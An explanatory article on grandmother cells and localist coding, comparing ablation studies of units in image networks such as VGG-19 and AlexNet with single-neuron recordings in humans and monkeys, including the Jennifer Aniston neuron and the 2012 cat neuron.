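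In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) studied a VGG-16 trained on faces, in which some units responded to one of 50 celebrities and others to several. When they removed all the single-celebrity units, the network could still tell the celebrities apart well, and the loss was similar to that from removing a random 10% of units. Removing all the units that responded to several celebrities did even less harm. Each type could apparently make up for the loss of the other.

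### Face units and dog breeds

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) came closest to testing whether a network needs such units to recognise a broad category, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels and added a simple classifier for the 1,000 classes. Using a separate set of pictures, they identified units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then set all the units of one type to zero in every layer and measured the loss for each class.

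Removing the face units lowered accuracy most for several dog breeds and for classes whose photographs often contain people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle". For the ten most affected classes, the share of images with the right answer among the network's top five fell by 53.2 points. Removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points for the same classes. The researchers used different photographs to choose the ten classes and to measure the loss, so chance cannot explain much of this gap. Removing random groups of units of the same size had no such effect on particular classes.

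Visual similarity explains the losses in recognition better than the category "animal" does. Removing the body units mostly reduced recognition of animals and clothing, while removing the word units reduced recognition of insects, perhaps because insects and letters both consist of thin lines. If the network relied on one group of units for all animals, removing that group should have reduced recognition of both dogs and insects.

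Prince and colleagues also found that the more strongly a class normally activated a group of units, the more the network's accuracy on that class fell without them (the average correlation was −0.57). An activation map is therefore some evidence of which units the network uses to recognise a category, at least for large groups of similar units.

Other recent ablations also remove units in groups:

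- *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found that suppressing the top 10% of face-selective units in a model's vision encoder selectively impaired face recognition. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report faces in nearly all pictures.
- *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced groups of connected units in vision transformers. Removing these groups cost 33.85 points of accuracy, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random units.
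- *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) removed 70% of the channels that a network used to recognise Birman cats. The probability of the correct answer was still 0.83 when the order of removal was random, but 0.61 when the channels most closely linked to the cat's tail went first.

None of these experiments removes a single animal unit and measures the effect on all animal classes. This would be easy for neuron 445, because adding up VGG-19's probabilities for the 398 animal classes gives a probability for "animal". By this measure, a husky that the network mistakes for a malamute would still count as correctly recognised as an animal.

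Removing neuron 445 alone would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. Networks of this kind rarely confuse animals with objects, and in HINT's test on VGG16, random units located birds nearly as well as the top-ranked ones. A better experiment would remove neuron 445, then also remove the next units in HINT's ranking one by one, and compare the results with those from removing equally active random units. If accuracy for "animal" fell no faster with the ranked units than with the random ones, VGG-19 would not depend on the ranked units in particular, however well their maps fit the category.

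## What is a grandmother cell, and has one been found in a brain or a network?

A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that stands for one particular thing. Neuroscientists have disagreed about whether brains contain any since the late 1960s, long before image networks worked well, and their argument is much like the one about neuron 445. In network studies, the term strictly means a localist unit. Brain researchers mostly use it more loosely, and their definitions vary.

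### Portnoy's mother

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT around 1969. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) reprints it. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in a photograph, as a caricature or upside down. He removes these neurons from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a novel by Philip Roth. Afterwards Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has no concept of his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to studying grandmother cells.

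In Lettvin's story, thousands of cells represent Portnoy's mother, so the death of a few would not matter. The story also separates an individual from a category, because Portnoy loses the idea of his own mother but keeps the general idea of a mother. A unit for "animal" would be like that general idea.

Lettvin did not know that the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed such cells in earnest in a 1967 book. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that neurons early in the visual system respond to simple things, such as lines at a certain angle, and that neurons at later stages combine these responses. Konorski supposed that this combining continues until single neurons, which he called gnostic neurons, respond to faces, hands, places or living things. He also expected neurons for similar things to lie together, because damage to one part of the brain can leave a person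 unable to recognise faces in particular.

In the early 1970s Gross and colleagues, who knew the book, found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively for hands and faces. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Many researchers took them as evidence for grandmother cells. But even the most selective face cells usually also fire, though more weakly, for several other faces. Gross therefore thinks that groups of these cells together identify a particular face.

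In 1972, Horace Barlow took a middle position between William James's single "pontifical" cell, to which consciousness was attached, and Charles Sherrington's reply, a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow suggested cardinals, who rank below the pope and are more numerous. Ison and Quian Quiroga (2008) write in *Selectivity and invariance for visual object perception* that, in Barlow's proposal, a fairly small number of active neurons causes each perception while most others stay silent. Neuroscientists now call this sparse coding, and *The Value of Failure in Science* treats it as the useful idea that grew out of a failed one.

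### Three meanings of the term

Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful thing. Nobody can fully confirm that a neuron meets this definition, because that would mean testing it on everything there is.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes a looser definition from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who defended grandmother cells in a 2009 paper. In it, the neuron codes for one familiar thing, and a researcher can interpret its output without looking at other neurons. The neuron may still fire somewhat for similar things. Bowers's *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* explains that the brain identifies the thing when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

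A third meaning concerns whether the cell helps cause recognition. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective neurons exist but doubt that they contribute much to recognition. They compare these neurons to a coloured light on a food-serving machine that always shows correctly which dish is coming, although the machine would serve the same dish without it.

Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second when you see your grandmother, 10 times a second when you see her sister, and never otherwise. It is not a grandmother cell by Gross's definition, but it can be one by Bowers's, since a threshold of 30 separates the two women. A recording of its firing can't show whether it is one in the causal sense, because that depends on what the rest of the brain does with its signal.

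### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The best-known candidates come from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in these patients for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and the patients can look at pictures in the meantime. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe of eight patients. This region includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. They first showed the patients about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Later the same day, they showed three to eight versions of whatever had produced a response.

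The electrodes picked up 993 separate signals, about a third of them from single neurons and the rest from small groups whose neurons the researchers could not tell apart. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and on average to 2.8% of the pictures. In 51 cases the response was invariant, meaning that it separated the pictures of one person or thing from the rest better than it separated any of 99 random sets of pictures. The invariant responses were to people in 38 cases, landmarks in six, animals in five and foods in two.

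One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. Its AUC was 1.00, meaning that each of the seven pictures made it fire more than any other picture did. It therefore passes the localist test that every hidden unit in Gale and colleagues' AlexNet study failed, though it was tested on only 87 pictures. The neuron did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, but the researchers did not count those as pictures of Aniston. If they had, the neuron would have failed the test.

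Another neuron, with an AUC of 0.99, responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A small group of neurons in a third patient responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera", and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Visual similarity cannot explain the responses to names, either here or in CLIP's spider unit. However, only eight of the 132 responsive signals reacted to both a person or thing and its name.

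According to the review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, researchers could use these neurons to work out which person a patient was looking at, but generally not which picture of that person. The neurons' firing can also depend on what a patient is thinking about. Roy describes a 2010 experiment in which patients looked at two overlaid pictures and tried to strengthen one by concentrating on it. A computer adjusted the pictures according to the firing of four neurons, and the patients succeeded in 596 of 864 attempts. No unit in VGG-19 could respond this way, because its activity depends entirely on the picture it receives.

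Quian Quiroga and colleagues do not claim to have found neurons that each code for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant signals responded to two different people or things, and the patients saw only a tiny share of all possible pictures. If a neuron had only one trigger, a half-hour session would also be very unlikely to find it. Ison and Quian Quiroga report that the Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

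### How many things does one neuron respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, tried to estimate the number. They looked for *a*, the share of all the things a person knows that make a given neuron fire. If a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, and every value of *a* was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

```
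density of a  =  (S + 1) · (S choose s) · a^s · (1 − a)^(S − s)

mean of a     =  (s + 1) / (S + 2)
```

If a neuron responds to one picture out of 100, the mean estimate of the share of things it responds to is 2/102, or about 2%. For a person who knows 20,000 things, this would be about 400 things, even if the neuron really responds to just one. A hundred pictures are therefore too few to determine whether a single neuron responds to only one thing.

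The researchers therefore pooled all the signals from each session. From 1,425 signals in 11 patients, they estimated that a neuron responds to a mean of 0.54% of the things a person recognises. If a person recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so each thing would activate about 5 million neurons.

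The model only partly fits the recordings. For a typical session with 42 signals, it predicts that about 16 will respond to something, but on average only about eight did. The number of pictures that produced a response was much closer to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9). Probably some neurons respond to many things and others to very few, in which case the average is a poor guide to the most selective ones. Waydo and colleagues also think their estimate may be too high, because the patients mostly saw things they knew well and because electrodes tend to miss silent neurons.

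Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things could all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reject this with a calculation. If each neuron responded to one thing, and that thing was 0.2% of everything the patient knew, the patient would know only 500 things. This is convincing if the neurons cover everything a person knows. But Waydo and colleagues mention the possibility that the neurons represent perhaps a few hundred things that are currently familiar or recent. Each neuron might then respond to only one or a few of them.

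### Bowers's argument and the replies

Bowers's 2009 paper argued against parallel distributed processing (PDP), a school of network modelling closely associated with James McClelland. As Bowers describes it, PDP represents each thing as a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Bowers argued that recordings from single neurons fit grandmother cells better than they fit PDP.

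The argument starts by limiting the hypothesis to familiar things. Critics often object that the brain has too few neurons to represent everything a person might see. Twenty neurons can represent only 20 things if each neuron stands for one thing, but about a million if each thing is represented by a pattern of on and off neurons. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a tulip on McClelland's dining table, which surely has no neuron of its own. Bowers answers that a neuron for tulips in general is enough, unless McClelland can tell this tulip from others. Neurons at earlier stages could account for how vividly a person sees a particular tulip.

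This reply deals with the shortage of neurons, but Plaut and McClelland raise another objection that is harder to answer. There are many kinds of tulip, and however we divide them among neurons, some situation will require a distinction that a single neuron doesn't make. If earlier neurons make the distinction, recognition again depends on a pattern across many neurons. An "animal" unit in VGG-19 would have the same limitation, since it could not help to tell a husky from a malamute.

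Bowers also distinguishes what a neuron responds to from what it codes for. In a model of reading that McClelland helped develop, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue", although it codes only for "blue". A face cell that fires weakly for several faces might likewise code for just one. Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for", and suggest that it must refer to knowledge stored in connections. If the unit for "time" is removed, the reading model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, although its letter units still work. But a recording measures activity, so it cannot show whether a neuron codes for one thing in this sense. The objection is strong, and it applies equally to the activation maps of neuron 445.

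Bowers's last argument is that brains contain highly selective neurons, which he says PDP does not predict. Plaut and McClelland reply that PDP does not rule such neurons out. Their networks learn whatever code suits the task, and tasks in which similar inputs need different answers, such as recognising words or faces, tend to produce sparser activity. They also consider the evidence weak. In one study of monkeys, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one face out of 27, but this leaves open what the other 849 neurons do and how this one would have responded to more faces.

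Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, doubt that the choice between the two camps is real. They place distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes on a single scale and would rather measure sparseness than argue over names. They think the brain may use distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas. Their advice is sensible when researchers can test a neuron on only a hundred pictures. But researchers can test a network's unit on a million, so the strict question has an answer for that unit, at least for those pictures.

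The dispute resumed in 2017, when Chang and Tsao found that face neurons in monkeys respond to single dimensions of a 50-dimensional space of faces, and that the pattern of activity across about 200 of these neurons identifies a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objects that the human faces in the experiment were unfamiliar to the monkeys, while the hypothesis is about familiar ones. The objection is fair, and a better experiment would use faces the monkeys know well.

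In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same complaint about other studies. But Gale and Martin's own unsuccessful search for localist units in AlexNet met this condition, because the network had been trained on all the classes.

### A neuron for a person and a neuron for a category

A unit for "animal" would be a category cell rather than a cell for one individual. The Aniston neuron has to respond to different pictures of the same person, while an animal unit has to respond to animals that look as different as a husky, a hen and a lizard.

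Coltheart (2017), in *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed representation*, distinguishes grandmother cells from gnostic units. A grandmother cell responds to one object, such as one's own car, and a gnostic unit responds to all members of a category, such as all cars. Roy counts both as grandmother cells, because a category is a complex concept too. Coltheart's usage is clearer, since evidence for one kind of cell is not evidence for the other.

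Plaut and McClelland add that a code is localist only relative to a particular set of things. In the reading model, the letter units are localist for letters, but each word activates several of them, so they are distributed for words. Similarly, VGG-19's output layer has one unit for each ImageNet class, but "animal" corresponds to a pattern over 398 of those units.

Brains do contain neurons that prefer certain categories, but a preference is a much weaker finding than detection. The animal responses in the 2005 study were to particular kinds of animal (spiders, seals and horses). In 2011 Florian Mormann and colleagues reported a broader preference after analysing 489 neurons from 41 patients in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Neurons in the right amygdala favoured pictures of animals, and how pleasant or exciting the animals were did not seem to explain it.

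David Freedman and colleagues provided more convincing evidence in 2001. They trained monkeys to sort computer-generated pictures into cats and dogs. Many of the pictures were blends, and anything more than half cat counted as a cat. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog is closer in shape to one of 40% cat and 60% dog than to a pure cat. Yet neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tended to respond to the 60% cat as they did to other cats. After the researchers retrained a monkey to sort the same pictures into new groups, the neurons' activity reflected the new groups.

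These neurons follow the category even when it conflicts with appearance. No published test has shown that neuron 445 does the same. However, the monkeys learned the two categories directly, whereas VGG-19 never receives the label "animal". A closer comparison would be a network trained to output "cat" or "dog", where units that follow the two labels would be unsurprising.

Other recordings suggest that many neurons together represent a category. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded from 4,917 neurons in 25 patients, who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. Classifiers that used the neurons' combined activity could name the category of pictures they had not trained on. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025), which covered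 five categories and 721 neurons, also reported that the code for each category was distributed over the recorded neurons, with each neuron contributing only at certain moments.

*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) found sparse coding for individual remembered items. This coding appeared only in the hippocampus, and only for items that had raised the neurons' firing when people first saw them. So far, the human recordings make a selective neuron more plausible for a single person or event than for a category as broad as "animal".

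### Recognising trees without the tree neurons

Thomas and French base their doubts about causes on a study of monkeys that had learned to distinguish about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. The researchers recorded from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, of which 57 responded only to trees or only to non-trees. A simple network classified the recordings as tree or non-tree with 83% accuracy. Leaving out the 57 selective neurons did not change the accuracy significantly, but it fell sharply without another 49 that responded to both groups and more strongly to one.

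The selective neurons were of little use because each responded to too few pictures, and none responded to every picture in its preferred group. They had high precision but low recall, much like AlexNet's butterfly unit at its top-60 threshold.

The result supports a distributed code for "tree", but it is weaker evidence than an ablation would give, because the researchers removed the neurons from the data and not from the monkey. The simple network still had data from 162 neurons, and it may have used information that the monkey's brain ignores. Since none of the selective neurons responded to all trees, the study also could not show what a neuron for the whole category would contribute.

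Causal evidence is better for faces. Ison and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which Afraz and colleagues electrically stimulated small clusters of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex while monkeys sorted pictures. At 19 of 31 face-selective sites, stimulation made the monkeys significantly more likely to choose "face". Selective neurons in this area therefore influence recognition, at least in clusters.

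The Aniston neuron, the most famous candidate, is probably not a grandmother cell for recognition under the causal definition. After a 1953 operation removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain, a patient known as H.M. could still recognise people and objects but could no longer form new memories of facts and events. Ison and Quian Quiroga conclude that the brain does not need the neuron to recognise Aniston, although it may need the neuron to remember having seen her.

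Thomas and French also argue from patients with brain damage. If grandmother cells mattered, some patients should lose the ability to recognise just one person, but Thomas and French have found no such case. Patients usually lose broad groups, such as animals or fruit and vegetables. This argument is less convincing, because Thomas and French also point out that neurons for similar things lie close together. Damage that destroyed all the cells for one grandmother would probably destroy the cells for other people too.

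### Holding several words at once

If a brain can recognise things without dedicated cells, it needs some other reason to have such selective ones. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, suggest that the reason is short-term memory, which has to keep several things active together. Suppose four units represent four names in one of two ways:

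```
            distributed      dedicated

MONICA      1  1  0  0       1  0  0  0
JOEY        0  0  1  1       0  1  0  0
ROSS        1  0  1  0       0  0  1  0
RACHEL      0  1  0  1       0  0  0  1
```

In the distributed code, MONICA and JOEY together switch on all four units. ROSS and RACHEL do the same, so you can't tell from the units which pair is in memory. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. Dedicated units avoid this ambiguity, as a University of Bristol news item about the study explains.

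The researchers tested the idea with recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves and so can keep earlier inputs active. The networks learned localist units when they had to hold several words at once, but not when they trained on one word at a time. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues continued this work in 2016 in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*.

These experiments show that a task's demands can produce localist units without anyone building them in, but a network can avoid the catastrophe without such units. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each word activates ten of them at random. Two words then activate about twenty units, and the chance that all ten units of some other word are among those twenty is less than one in a million billion. A sparse code would therefore be almost as safe as dedicated units. The superposition hypothesis about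 image networks relies on something similar.

VGG-19 and AlexNet are under little pressure of this kind, because they process one picture at a time and each picture has one correct label. Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks*, argues that standard feed-forward networks, in which activity flows in only one direction, cannot keep several concepts active at once. If Bowers and colleagues are right about what causes localist units, it is unsurprising that AlexNet's hidden layers have none. Such units would be more likely in a recurrent network that has to remember all the objects in a picture.

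### The cat neuron of 2012

The most famous category unit in an image network is the "cat neuron" that Quoc Le and colleagues reported in 2012. They trained a very large network on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. They then tested each unit on a mixture of cat faces and other pictures, using the threshold that gave that unit its highest accuracy. The best unit classified 74.8% of the pictures correctly. For human faces, the best unit reached 81.7%.

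Only about 35% of the pictures in the cat test showed cats, so a unit that never fired would have been right 64.8% of the time. The cat neuron was right 74.8% of the time, about as often as a unit that fired on half of the cats and 12% of the other pictures. A localist unit would have scored 100%. The cat neuron was still an important finding, because the network had formed a preference for cats without receiving the label. But the researchers also computed the picture that would activate the unit most. That picture looks unmistakably like a cat's face, and it became much better known than the unit's accuracy.
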